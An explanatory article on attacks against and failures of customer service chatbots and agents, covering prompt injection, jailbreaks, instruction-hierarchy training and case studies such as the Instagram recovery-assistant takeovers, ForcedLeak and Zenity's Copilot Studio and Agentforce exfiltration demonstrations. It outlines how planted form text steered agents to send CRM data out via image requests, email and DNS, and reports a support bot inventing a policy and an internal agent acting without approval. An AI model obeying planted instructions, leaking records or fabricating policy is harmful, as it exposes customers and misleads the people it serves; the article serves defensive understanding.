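# Manipulated customer service chatbots: leaked records, evaded filters and discriminatory decisions

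## How a customer service chatbot works and where it can be manipulated

A customer service chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers, in writing or by voice. Older ones followed scripts. The customer picked from a menu or typed a keyword, and the program returned a prepared answer. Newer ones run on large language models, which can reply to almost any text. Many can also call tools, for example to look up an order, pay a refund or reset a password. A chatbot that can call tools is called an agent.

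A customer service chatbot can expose a customer's data to the wrong person, produce content the company forbids, or promise money nobody approved. It can also serve some customers worse than others because of their race, dialect or another protected trait. Attackers cause some of these harms by manipulating the chatbot, while the rest come from ordinary software faults, model mistakes and bias. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of how the chatbot works.

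AI agents are now common in customer service, though most of the figures come from firms that sell them. Salesforce's *State of Service* surveyed 3,075 service professionals in March and April 2026. Of these, 66% said their organisation used AI that takes actions, up from 39% a year earlier. AI acted alone in 40% of the cases it took part in resolving. Most customer service agents could access at least some sensitive data, and a minority had full access.

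How much companies let the agents do is less settled. *Over 50% of brands have Adopted Agentic AI According to Survey* reports that Infobip, another vendor, found that 53% of enterprises had deployed them, but adoption was 28% for managing deliveries and 15% for returns and refunds. In PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), 90% of retailers limited AI agents to looking things up, though this figure covers all kinds of agents. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports that 74% of the leaders in a survey for the vendor Sinch had rolled back or shut down a customer service agent. Suppliers are still giving agents more powers. Amazon's cloud division now offers agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI*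 (2026) reports that a human adviser at L'Oréal can now issue a discount code by typing a prompt, which used to take about 15 screens and 10 minutes.

### From a message to a changed address

Suppose an online shop called Larkfield sells garden tools. Nadia bought a hedge trimmer there, order 4417, but moved house before it shipped. She logs in, opens the chat window and asks Larkfield to send the order to her new address.

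Five parties influence what happens next. The model developer, a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trained the language model and decided what it should refuse to do for anyone. Larkfield, the operator, deploys the chatbot, writes its instructions and chooses which Larkfield systems it may access. A platform vendor supplies the software that connects Larkfield's website and data to the model. Nadia controls only what she types. The fifth party is an outsider who never opens the chat but writes text that the model will read, such as a question on a public product page.

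The vendor's role varies. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 17 chatbot plugins for websites, describes some that connect the site's server directly to the model developer and others that route everything through the vendor. Larkfield uses the second kind.

The vendor's software places Nadia's message inside a longer text before sending it to the model. This text starts with the system prompt, which holds Larkfield's standing instructions. These might restrict the chatbot to Larkfield's products and orders, and allow an address change only while the order is still in the warehouse. The text also lists the two tools Larkfield has provided, one that fetches an order and one that changes its address, with a line on what each does and how to request it.

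Next, the software adds the conversation history, which it has to do every time because the model keeps nothing from one run to the next. It then searches Larkfield's help and product pages for passages that seem relevant to the question and adds the best matches, a step called retrieval. A filter, which is a separate check on the model's input or output, may screen the text before the model receives it.

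The model first outputs a short piece of structured text, addressed to the vendor's software rather than to Nadia, that names the order-fetching tool and gives the number 4417. The model has no connection of its own to the order database, so the software recognises the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the same loop, repeated until the model marks its turn as finished.

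On the second run the model has everything from the first run plus the order record: Nadia's name, the trimmer, the old address and a status of "not yet shipped". The order satisfies the warehouse rule, so the model writes a second tool call with the order number and the new address. The software makes the change and adds a confirmation. On the third run the model writes a sentence for Nadia, and an output filter may check it before she sees it. Nadia sees only her own message and that sentence, not the system prompt, the retrieved passages, the record or either tool call.

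Whose permissions the two tool calls used depends on how Larkfield connected its order system, and the chat doesn't show this. The software may log in with one of Larkfield's own accounts, which can open and change every order in the shop. Or it may pass along proof of Nadia's login, so that the order system opens only her orders. The trimmer goes to the right house either way, but the difference matters when somebody asks about someone else's order.

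### Instructions and data in one stream

By the third run, the model's input contains text from Larkfield, Nadia, the website, the order database and the model itself. Markers divide this text into messages and give each one a role. In OpenAI's format, Nadia's messages have the role "user", the model's have "assistant" and the results of functions have "tool". OpenAI reserves "system" for itself, so Larkfield's system prompt would be sent as a "developer" message. Other firms use different labels for roughly the same ranks. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) compares the formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and finds that standing instructions rank above user messages, with tool results at the bottom.

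The markers help, but they sit in the same sequence as everything else. Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a well-built shop website sends its database a fixed command and passes what the customer types separately, as a value that the database will not execute. A language model receives instructions and data through one channel. It computes each next fragment of text from the whole sequence, so whether a sentence works as an instruction or only as information depends on what the model learned in training about wording, position and role. Kaya and colleagues attribute prompt injection to this shared channel and place it in the same family as the older injection attacks on databases.

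Larkfield also cannot have the model disregard every instruction except Larkfield's, because Nadia's request is itself an instruction and the service consists of carrying it out.

Direct prompt injection is input from the person chatting that makes the model depart from the operator's instructions. Suppose another customer wants to change the address on an order that has already left the warehouse. He might write a message that imitates a policy change from Larkfield, hoping the model will treat it as real and call the address tool anyway. This can work because a model can mistake authoritative-sounding text for a real instruction from the operator.

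In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads from elsewhere, such as a review, an email or a customer record. For example, an outsider posts a question about hedge trimmers on Larkfield's product page and includes an instruction for the chatbot, without ever using the chat window. Days later Nadia asks an ordinary question about her trimmer, retrieval picks up that passage, and the model writes its second tool call with an address she never gave.

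A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Kaya and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak sets a user against the model developer, while prompt injection also involves the company that built the application. If a visitor gets Larkfield's chatbot to write a school essay, that is direct prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because the model developer does not object to essays. If the visitor gets it to explain how to make a poison from garden chemicals, that is a jailbreak, whatever Larkfield's prompt contains.

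Researchers do not all classify these attacks this way. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a conflict between instructions, in which a user tries to override a higher-priority instruction to be safe. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observe that jailbreaks often don't contradict any earlier instruction in the conversation, because the refusal comes from training. They also point out that prompt injection targets the application built on the model. For a shop, this is the practical difference, because the application holds the order records and can change them.

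### Ranking the instructions

Model developers have tried to train the missing separation into the model. The instruction hierarchy trains a model to give the operator's messages priority over the customer's, and the customer's over retrieved text and tool results. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, compared the models of 2024 to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges. They generated conversations in which a lower-priority instruction conflicted with a higher-priority one, and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority instruction. They also trained it to comply with harmless requests, such as asking a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish.

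The method improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt by 63%, and its resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. Merely describing the ranking in the system prompt helped far less. The model also refused some harmless messages that looked like attacks, and the researchers expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

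*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, defines the ranking mathematically. B₀ is the set of all possible replies, and Cᵢ is the set of replies that the i-th role's instructions allow, with the roles ordered system, developer, user, tool. If Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ overlap, Bᵢ is the overlap. If they don't, Bᵢ is Bᵢ₋₁, and the lower instruction is ignored. Larkfield permits address changes before dispatch, so Nadia's request overlaps with what Larkfield allows and the model should follow it. The request to redirect a parcel already on the road has no overlap and should fail.

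Read literally, this rule lets the chatbot follow a stranger's instruction as long as no higher-ranking instruction conflicts with it. The chatbot could follow a planted sentence telling it to recommend some other website if neither Larkfield nor Nadia had ruled that out. OpenAI set a stricter rule in the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, which it has since revised: tool output has "no authority", and the model should ignore instructions inside it unless someone higher up has delegated authority to them.

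Whichever rule a developer picks, the model has only a learned tendency to follow it, and no separate program enforces it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's production models do not fully match the document. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right outputs in training for reasons that produce wrong ones later. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models gave too much weight to the lower-priority request. The ranking also depends on labeling each piece of text with its true source. If the vendor's software pastes a question from a product page into the system prompt, a stranger's words get the same rank as Larkfield's instructions.

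The usual measure of the remaining risk is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini, a small model, on simple tasks such as getting it to reveal a PIN it had been instructed to keep secret. The attackers could revise their messages as often as they liked, and those who succeeded shared a bounty.

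| Version under attack | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| With hierarchy training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| With training and an output filter | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The model in the first row fails more than a third of the time in one column and almost never in another. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, 33 attempts would produce at least one success 39% of the time (1 − 0.985³³), close to the 36.2% in the test. The same rough calculation gives 19% for the trained model, well above the actual 11.7%, presumably because some tasks resist nearly every attack. Still, a low success rate per attempt gives a shop little protection when anyone can keep reopening its chat window to try again.

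A model's resistance also depends on whether the attacks can adapt. On OpenAI's internal set of fixed prompt injections, the training raised the model's resistance from 44% to 100%. But when Guo and colleagues trained a second model to attack the hardened one on the simpler tasks, the attacker succeeded more often as its training went on. None of these tasks involved a shop's orders, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to a chatbot that handles them.

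### Who is asking, and what they may do

Even a perfect instruction hierarchy would not prevent every manipulation. Suppose a thief opens the chat, gives Nadia's order number and politely asks to change the delivery address. Larkfield's instructions allow address changes before dispatch, so his request doesn't conflict with them. The model can follow every instruction in the right order and still send Nadia's trimmer to him.

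Computer security distinguishes authentication from authorisation. Authentication is checking who someone is, for example with a password or a code sent to a known phone. Authorisation is checking what that person is allowed to see or do. Nadia's login authenticates her, and a rule that her account may change order 4417 but not order 4418 is authorisation. If a system authenticates her correctly but lacks that rule, she could redirect a neighbour's parcel by typing a different order number.

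The model is poorly suited to doing either job alone because it has only text to go on, and a message claiming to come from Nadia looks the same whoever typed it. If Larkfield's only protection is a line in the system prompt telling the model to change an order only for its owner, the model is performing the authorisation check, and a prompt injection that works on the model also defeats the check. If the order system itself rejects requests for orders outside the logged-in account, an attacker may still manipulate the model into requesting order 4418, but the request will fail.

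That does not stop the outsider's sentence on the product page from working. When the sentence steers the model during Nadia's chat, the tool call carries Nadia's login and concerns her own order, so the order system accepts it. To catch the changed address, Larkfield would need a check on the address itself that the model can't control, such as requiring Nadia to approve the new address before it is saved.

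## What counts as manipulation: the Instagram account takeovers and other hard cases

The thief who politely asks for Nadia's parcel and the outsider who plants a sentence on Larkfield's product page can both end up with her hedge trimmer, but Larkfield would have to fix a different fault in each case. The thief exploits a missing check on who owns an order, while the outsider exploits a model that follows planted text. A journalist could describe either case as a hacked chatbot, and might use the same words for a server full of old chats that somebody left open to the internet.

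### Sorting incidents by cause

Three questions help to tell such incidents apart.

A case counts as manipulation if someone crafted input for the chatbot in order to change the outcome. This includes text typed into the chat window and text planted where the model will read it. It excludes breaking into the server that stores the conversations, because the model never processes what the intruder types.

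The model's judgment decided the outcome if a model that kept to the operator's instructions and to the facts would have produced a different result. It did not in the case of the polite thief, because Larkfield's instructions allowed what he asked for.

Ordinary program code can prevent some of these failures but not others. A fixed rule can check whether an order number belongs to the logged-in customer, but nobody can write one that recognises every piece of bad advice about a product such as a hedge trimmer.

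The answers to the first two questions combine into four classes of cause. The third mostly shows where the repair has to go.

| Class | Crafted input for the chatbot? | Model's judgment decided? | Ordinary code would have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated model | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Missing check around the model | Usually | No | Yes |
| Model error without an attacker | No | Yes | Sometimes |
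| Ordinary breach, with the chatbot only as the place where data was stored | No | No | Often, but outside the chat |

The second row includes "usually" because the same missing check can expose a record without an attack, as when a customer mistypes her order number and gets a neighbour's record. Worse service for people who write in a particular dialect also needs no attacker, so it normally belongs in the third row.

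One incident can have two causes. The customer who redirects a dispatched parcel by imitating a policy change has manipulated the model, but the system also lacked code to check the order's status, which would have stopped him. If Larkfield records only the manipulation, it will probably look for a model that resists manipulation better. Even Guo and colleagues' hardened model was sometimes manipulated, whereas a status check in code would block the redirect every time.

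### The Instagram account takeovers

Meta previewed an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in December 2025 and began rolling it out worldwide in March 2026. Meta (2026) promised that it could take actions as well as answer questions, usually responding in under five seconds. It could reset passwords on Facebook, and Instagram was to get the same capabilities later. Meta had also started offering it to people who couldn't log in, beginning with some cases in the United States and Canada. These users are hard to serve safely because they can't prove who they are by logging in.

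Over the last weekend of May 2026, pro-Iranian images and messages appeared on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June that instructions for taking over accounts were circulating on Telegram. The attackers had asked Meta's assistant to send account recovery messages to email addresses they controlled, then used those messages to set new passwords. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), the assistant seems to have treated a person's location, which an attacker can fake, as a sign that they owned the account. Some attackers wanted publicity, while others wanted short usernames, which people resell, and claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars.

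Meta had to report the breach to state authorities. According to its *Incident Notification* (2026) to the attorney general of Nebraska, dated 5 June, the company discovered the vulnerability on 31 May. The flaw was in an "AI-assisted account recovery system" called High Touch Support, and may have compromised the accounts of 37 people in that state. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine, and date the start of the breach to 17 April, 44 days before Meta discovered the vulnerability. Some people may have known about the flaw earlier, since Engadget cites a report by the news site 404 Media that Telegram users had been discussing it since March.

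The figure of 20,225 is an estimate. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted people whose passwords the support tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an attacker had probably entered. Some of them may have been owners recovering their own accounts, in which case the true number is lower.

In its *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to users on 12 June, Meta said an attacker who got in could see contact details, dates of birth, posts, photos, stories, direct messages and account activity, plus the contents of any connected Facebook or Threads account the attacker also entered. Meta told the authorities it had no evidence of what information, if any, the attackers had accessed. Account owners also had trouble getting help. CPO Magazine quotes one who spent six hours trying to reach a human and got four broken links from the support AI.

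It's unclear exactly when the danger ended. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, announced on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* mentions reports of attacks after the announcement. In a filing at the end of that week, Meta said it would repair the faulty check before relaunching the tool. Stone may have meant only that the tool was off. By the time of the 12 June notice, Meta had turned off the tool, cancelled unused reset links, required new passwords on the affected accounts and fixed the bug. It also began reviewing similar recovery systems elsewhere on its platforms.

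### Did two-factor authentication hold?

According to several reports, the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login besides the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. Quartz (2026) made this claim itself, while CPO Magazine attributed it to some of the victims. If the reports were right, Instagram users had no way to protect themselves from this attack.

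Later evidence, however, suggests that two-factor authentication did prevent takeovers. Meta stated that an attacker with a new password could log in only if the owner had not enabled it. According to Krebs on Security, the attackers who released the video also said their method had failed against every account that used it. Their admission deserves more weight than Meta's statement because they had reason to exaggerate what the method could do. On 10 June Engadget corrected its story to make clear that attackers had triggered password resets on protected accounts but had not been able to take them over.

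That correction suggests how the confusion arose. An owner's password could stop working even with two-factor authentication on, and she might conclude that somebody had got past the second step. The recovery process also involved a one-time code, which looks like a second factor. The attackers were probably using it only to confirm the email address they had just supplied, though Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that changing the address let them complete two-factor authentication.

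Meta's total of 20,225 accounts can't show whether the attackers got past two-factor authentication, because the company counted only accounts without it. Still, the attackers' admission and the correction make it likely that two-factor authentication stopped them.

### A compiler that overwrote the bills

The weakness in Instagram's recovery system is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record statistics about its use, so staff gave it permission to write files in its own directory.

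The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. He did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked the compiler's permission. The compiler overwrote the billing records with its output.

Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and Tymshare, with no way to specify which authority it was using for a particular file. He called such a program, which uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority, a confused deputy.

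He did not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, which had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Having the compiler check file names wouldn't have solved much, because customers sometimes had good reasons to write to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

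Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not designate it as the output file.

Instagram's recovery system fits this description closely. It had the authority to issue reset links for other people's accounts, and the person in the chat did not. That person supplied an account name and an email address, and the system used its own authority to connect the two. A rough equivalent of Hardy's remedy would be a reset function with no field for an email address, so the link could go only to the address on file. An attacker could still trigger a reset, but the message would reach the owner.

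The comparison is limited because Tymshare's compiler could use the customer's own permissions, while a person locked out of Instagram has no working login. Some people have also lost their old email address, so a function that writes only to that address can't help them. According to a security blog quoted by Krebs, relinking a lost address was one of the jobs Meta gave the assistant. Meta would have to verify these people's identities some other way before using its authority for them.

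Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally defined when a program is free of such attacks. They related this definition to information flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted input should not influence trusted actions. In the Instagram case, the untrusted input was an email address, and it determined where a trusted system sent the means of getting into somebody's account. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will rapidly multiply confused deputies. Semgrep sells security software, but the concern is reasonable, because an agent takes names and destinations from free text and often works with an account that has more permissions than the customer's.

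### Tricked by a request, or let down by a missing check

There are two explanations of what went wrong. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* quotes Meta's at length, from Amber Hannah, one of the company's lawyers. She says the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blames "a bug in a separate code path", which failed to verify that the email address matched the one on the account. As a result, she says, the system sent a reset link to the stranger's address instead of rejecting the request.

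Others described the chatbot as having been tricked. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, includes Meta's explanation but also describes hackers who "repeatedly tricked" the assistant. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher whom Krebs interviewed, compared the assistant to human support staff, whom a caller can persuade to give access to someone else's account.

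Two of the three questions are easy to answer here. The attackers did craft input for the chatbot, and ordinary code would have stopped them with a simple comparison of two email addresses. The disagreement is about the model's judgment, and on that point the evidence from the attack supports Meta's position. The videos show a plain request, with no elaborate story or forged instructions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection. A web form with fields for a username and an email address, connected to the same faulty code, would have sent the same links.

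But Meta's explanation defines "the tool" narrowly. Meta chose to let an assistant start password resets for people who had not logged in, and the assistant passed on whatever address they gave. If that was the intended behaviour, only one later check protected the account's owner, and that check did not work for at least six weeks. Willison objected to this arrangement, in which a chatbot could "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process". 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also blamed the decision to give a chatbot such functions. The critics are right about this, whichever piece of software contained the bug.

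Help Net Security also contrasted Meta's March promise of rigorous testing and safeguards with the outcome. This is slightly unfair, because the promise ends a passage about using AI to remove harmful content. But the same announcement describes an AI system that had stopped an account takeover by noticing a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, so Meta already knew what a takeover looks like.

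Hannah's explanation leaves open whether the assistant had instructions to accept only the address on file, which could slightly change the classification. If it did, the attackers got the model to disregard them, and this manipulation was a second cause of the incident. If it didn't, the attackers had no instructions to override. Either way, they got in because the address they gave wasn't compared with the one on file. Fixing that would protect the accounts even if a model or an employee were fooled, so the Instagram takeovers belong with the cases of missing checks.

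### Stolen tokens, an invented policy and exposed chats

Drift is a chatbot for company websites, owned by the sales software firm Salesloft. Many companies connected it to their Salesforce customer databases using access tokens, strings of characters that let one program into another without a password. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy records from the Salesforce databases of several hundred companies. Google's security researchers found that the attackers then searched the records for passwords and cloud access keys.

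The Drift case was an ordinary breach, because nobody had to send the chatbot a message and no model made a decision. It stretches that class a little, since much of the stolen data had never been in a chat and was reached through Drift's access tokens. An operator assessing what a breach of its chatbot could expose has to count everything the chatbot's tokens can access, as well as the conversations it stores.

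In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, were logged out when they switched computers. One of them asked support why. The reply said that a subscription covered only one device, but Cursor had no such policy. Michael Truell, one of its founders, wrote on Reddit that the answer had come from an AI support bot, and that the company was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. By then, some customers had said they were cancelling.

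The customer had asked an honest question and the model had made up the answer, so this was model error without an attacker. The same kind of error by Air Canada's chatbot led to Moffatt v. Air Canada. An operator can use ordinary code to restrict answers about policy to text that a person has approved, but no fixed rule will recognise an invented policy in freely written prose.

Model error can also expose data. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that an agent inside Meta gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval in March 2026. For about two hours, employees could see company and user data without permission. The agent served staff rather than customers, but the incident shows that a leak of personal data is not in itself evidence of an attack. The Instagram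 takeovers, also at Meta, happened two months later and had a different cause.

*302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that an October 2026 leak at the AI platform 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files, including private AI chats and business documents. A leak of stored files is an ordinary breach unless someone obtained them through the model.

The cause is clearer in a similar case from early 2026. Chat & Ask AI is an app that passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that the app's developer had misconfigured Firebase, the Google service that stored its data. Almost anyone could register as an "authenticated" user and read other people's conversations. The database held 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Malwarebytes'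 *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes the misconfiguration as well known and reports that the database also contained data from the developer's other apps.

This was again a failure of authorisation rather than authentication, and it involved no model. Firebase authenticated the visitor as a user, but no rule limited that user to his own chats. Even perfect models would not have protected the messages at any of the three companies. Such exposures are still serious, because people tell chatbots things they would never enter in a form, but the remedy is the one used for years on badly configured databases.

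### What incidents, demonstrations and experiments can establish

The Instagram takeovers establish that a support assistant with too much authority can cause thousands of people to lose their accounts. Meta's filings omit the number of failed attempts and the number of legitimate resets in the same weeks, so nobody can calculate how risky an average recovery request was. The explanation of the cause also comes from Meta, the company at fault, which knows its systems best but has a reason to protect its product.

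Incidents also reach the public unevenly. Companies have to report many breaches of personal data to state authorities, which is why a figure as exact as 20,225 exists. Cursor had no comparable duty to report an invented policy. That case became public because customers complained online, but customers who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain that it is wrong. A tally of known incidents will therefore overstate how common breaches are relative to model errors.

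In a demonstration, a researcher shows that an attack is possible, usually without harming anyone. The figure of 300 million exposed Chat & Ask AI messages comes from a demonstration in which an independent researcher gained access to the database and analysed a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users. This proved that the database was open, but not that anyone else had copied it, so "exposed" does not necessarily mean "stolen". Researchers also choose their targets and tend to publish their successes, so a conference talk showing ten broken chatbots is weak evidence that another ten would break.

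Controlled experiments can supply rates and comparisons. Guo and colleagues ran the same tasks on a model with their training and a model without it, so they could attribute a fall in successful attacks to the training. But such experiments are less realistic. The attackers in this one were after a made-up PIN, and no experiment of that kind would have found the missing comparison of email addresses at Meta, because that flaw was outside the model.

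Experiments matter more than incidents for detecting unequal treatment. A customer who gets a worse answer because of her dialect can't see what the company told other customers, but a researcher can send the same question many times in two dialects and compare the replies.

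## Customer records leaked by chatbots with database access

A chatbot can leak information to someone who should not have it even when nobody asks for it. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that, during testing, brought up strangers' bank balances in a chat about fishing. The best-documented cases, however, are demonstrations in which security researchers set out to get customer records from an agent connected to a company's database.

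### Reaching, retrieving and disclosing

Suppose a stranger wants the address on order 4418, which belongs to one of Nadia's neighbours. If Larkfield's software runs the order tool through an account that can open every order in the shop, the model has access to the neighbour's record before the conversation starts. When the stranger asks about order 4418 and the model calls the tool, the address becomes part of the text the model reads, but the stranger still can't see it. The model discloses the address only when it puts it somewhere he can read, such as a reply, an email or a request to a website he controls.

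Only disclosure is a leak, but access and retrieval affect how bad a leak can get. The model can leak only the records it can access, which might be one order or all of them. Once it looks up a record, that record stays in the conversation, so the model has to keep withholding details such as the address in every reply until the chat ends.

Security news often fails to distinguish these stages. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), another AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports leaks in its headline, but its summary describes only flaws that the firm Capsule Security found in Microsoft and Salesforce products.

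Attackers can reach customer records in two main ways. They can write directly to an agent that serves the public, if its tools can read every customer's record, which is more access than anyone it talks to should have. They can also use indirect prompt injection, planting text in a form or support ticket so that an employee's assistant later reads it and sends data out. Planted text is harder to stop with permissions alone, because the assistant may have exactly the access the employee needs.

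### A service agent that emailed its database to strangers

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents without writing code. One of the examples Microsoft showcased on YouTube was a customer service agent built by the consulting firm McKinsey. It received customers' emails, looked up missing details in customer databases and forwarded each request to the right representative. Researchers at the security firm Zenity suspected a problem with it and built a simplified replica, described in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*. They gave the replica a short file about customer accounts and connected it to Salesforce, customer relationship management (CRM) software that many companies use to store records of customers, sales contacts and deals.

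The replica responded to email from anyone, as Zenity says McKinsey's agent did. Writing as outsiders, the researchers first got it to send them the names of its data sources and tools, then used those names in further emails to steer it. The agent sent back the whole file, about ten rows long, and then dozens of complete Salesforce records, as many as would fit in one email. It retrieved and disclosed the records without any employee clicking or approving anything.

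The demonstration harmed no real customer because, as Mitchell (2025) reports in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, the Salesforce database was a sandbox, an isolated copy for testing. Zenity did not test McKinsey's own agent, so nobody outside the firm can say what it would have done. But the weakness lay mostly in the design, which the researchers had copied. Any stranger's email could start the agent, and its tools could read everyone's records.

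Zenity reported the attack to Microsoft in February 2025. Microsoft rated the problem critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 bounty, all before Zenity presented the attack at two security conferences in August. Security firms have an interest in alarming their customers, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) called Zenity's July write-up "sobering reading", although its author distrusts researchers' reports because so many exaggerate.

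Microsoft did not explain its fix, but Zenity concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a filter that recognises prompt injections. The filter blocked the emails Zenity had used, but Zenity expected other wording to get through. In December, *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), by the security firm Tenable, showed that a simple prompt injection could still get credit card data out of a Copilot Studio agent. If Zenity was right about the fix, this is unsurprising, because a filter on incoming text doesn't change which records the agent's tools can open.

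The number of real agents that had the same weakness is unknown. *Pwn the Enterprise*, an August 2025 newsletter by Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury, says the researchers found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Bargury claimed only to have found them, but Mitchell turned this into a warning that over 3,500 agents "remain wide open" to similar attacks. Some may have had no customer data to leak.

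Zenity advises operators to list the exact email addresses that may start an agent. This is sensible for an agent that serves a company's own staff, but not much help to a customer service department, which has to accept email from people the company doesn't know.

### Text planted in Salesforce's web forms

Salesforce offers Agentforce, a platform for building agents, and Web-to-Lead, which puts a form on a company's website and saves what visitors enter in the CRM as "leads", or possible customers. Anyone on the internet can fill in the form, and employees then ask the agent about the leads.

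The security firm Noma found in July 2025 that it could use the form to get data out of the CRM, and named the attack ForcedLeak. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) quotes Noma's report at length. Noma hid instructions in the form's description field, which had room for long text. Nothing happened until an employee asked the agent an ordinary question about the lead. The agent then carried out both the employee's request and the hidden instructions. It looked up other leads in the CRM and put their data into a request for an image from a server that Noma controlled.

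Salesforce only let its pages send such requests to web domains on a list, which should have stopped the attack. But one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it. Noma believed that getting data out "would have been impossible" without a way past the list. ForcedLeak happened because the model followed a stranger's instructions and the list was out of date. Fixing either problem would have prevented the leak.

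Noma reported the flaw on 28 July. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 on the industry's ten-point scale. Salesforce took back the expired domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output. Noma made the flaw public on 25 September.

By April 2026, Capsule Security had found another way to extract CRM data from Salesforce, which had already patched an earlier one. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that text entered in a public lead form could make an Agentforce agent send CRM data by email. Microsoft's Copilot had a similar flaw, in which text entered in a form could make it email customer data to an attacker. Both companies issued patches.

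A third finding followed in September 2026. Zenity again planted text in Salesforce's lead forms, and an agent collected data from the CRM, this time company names and deal sizes. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the data left through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network addresses. Salesforce's control on trusted addresses, introduced after ForcedLeak, did not stop it. Zenity told Salesforce in June, and Salesforce finished its fix on 18 August. The researchers had asked for fairly ordinary information, but the tool they used could typically read accounts and contacts too.

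All three attacks came in through the same kind of public form, but the data left through an image request, an email and a DNS lookup. Blocking such routes is worthwhile because data the agent has retrieved does no harm if it can't leave. Defenders have to keep looking for new routes, though, since an agent with several tools can send data in several ways. Salesforce learned of each of these three routes from outsiders.

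An assistant can cause a leak without revealing any records itself. In another of Zenity's demonstrations, described in Bargury's newsletter, the researchers planted text in support cases submitted through a web form. When a sales representative asked Einstein, Salesforce's assistant, about open cases, it changed the email address on every customer contact to one the attacker had chosen. As in the Instagram takeovers, the attacker only needed the software to accept a new address. The company's staff would then have sent data to the attacker by writing to their customers as usual. The attack worked only where a company had enabled a certain kind of action. Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on it, but gave no date for a fix and closed the ticket.

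### ServiceNow's default settings and its patched bug

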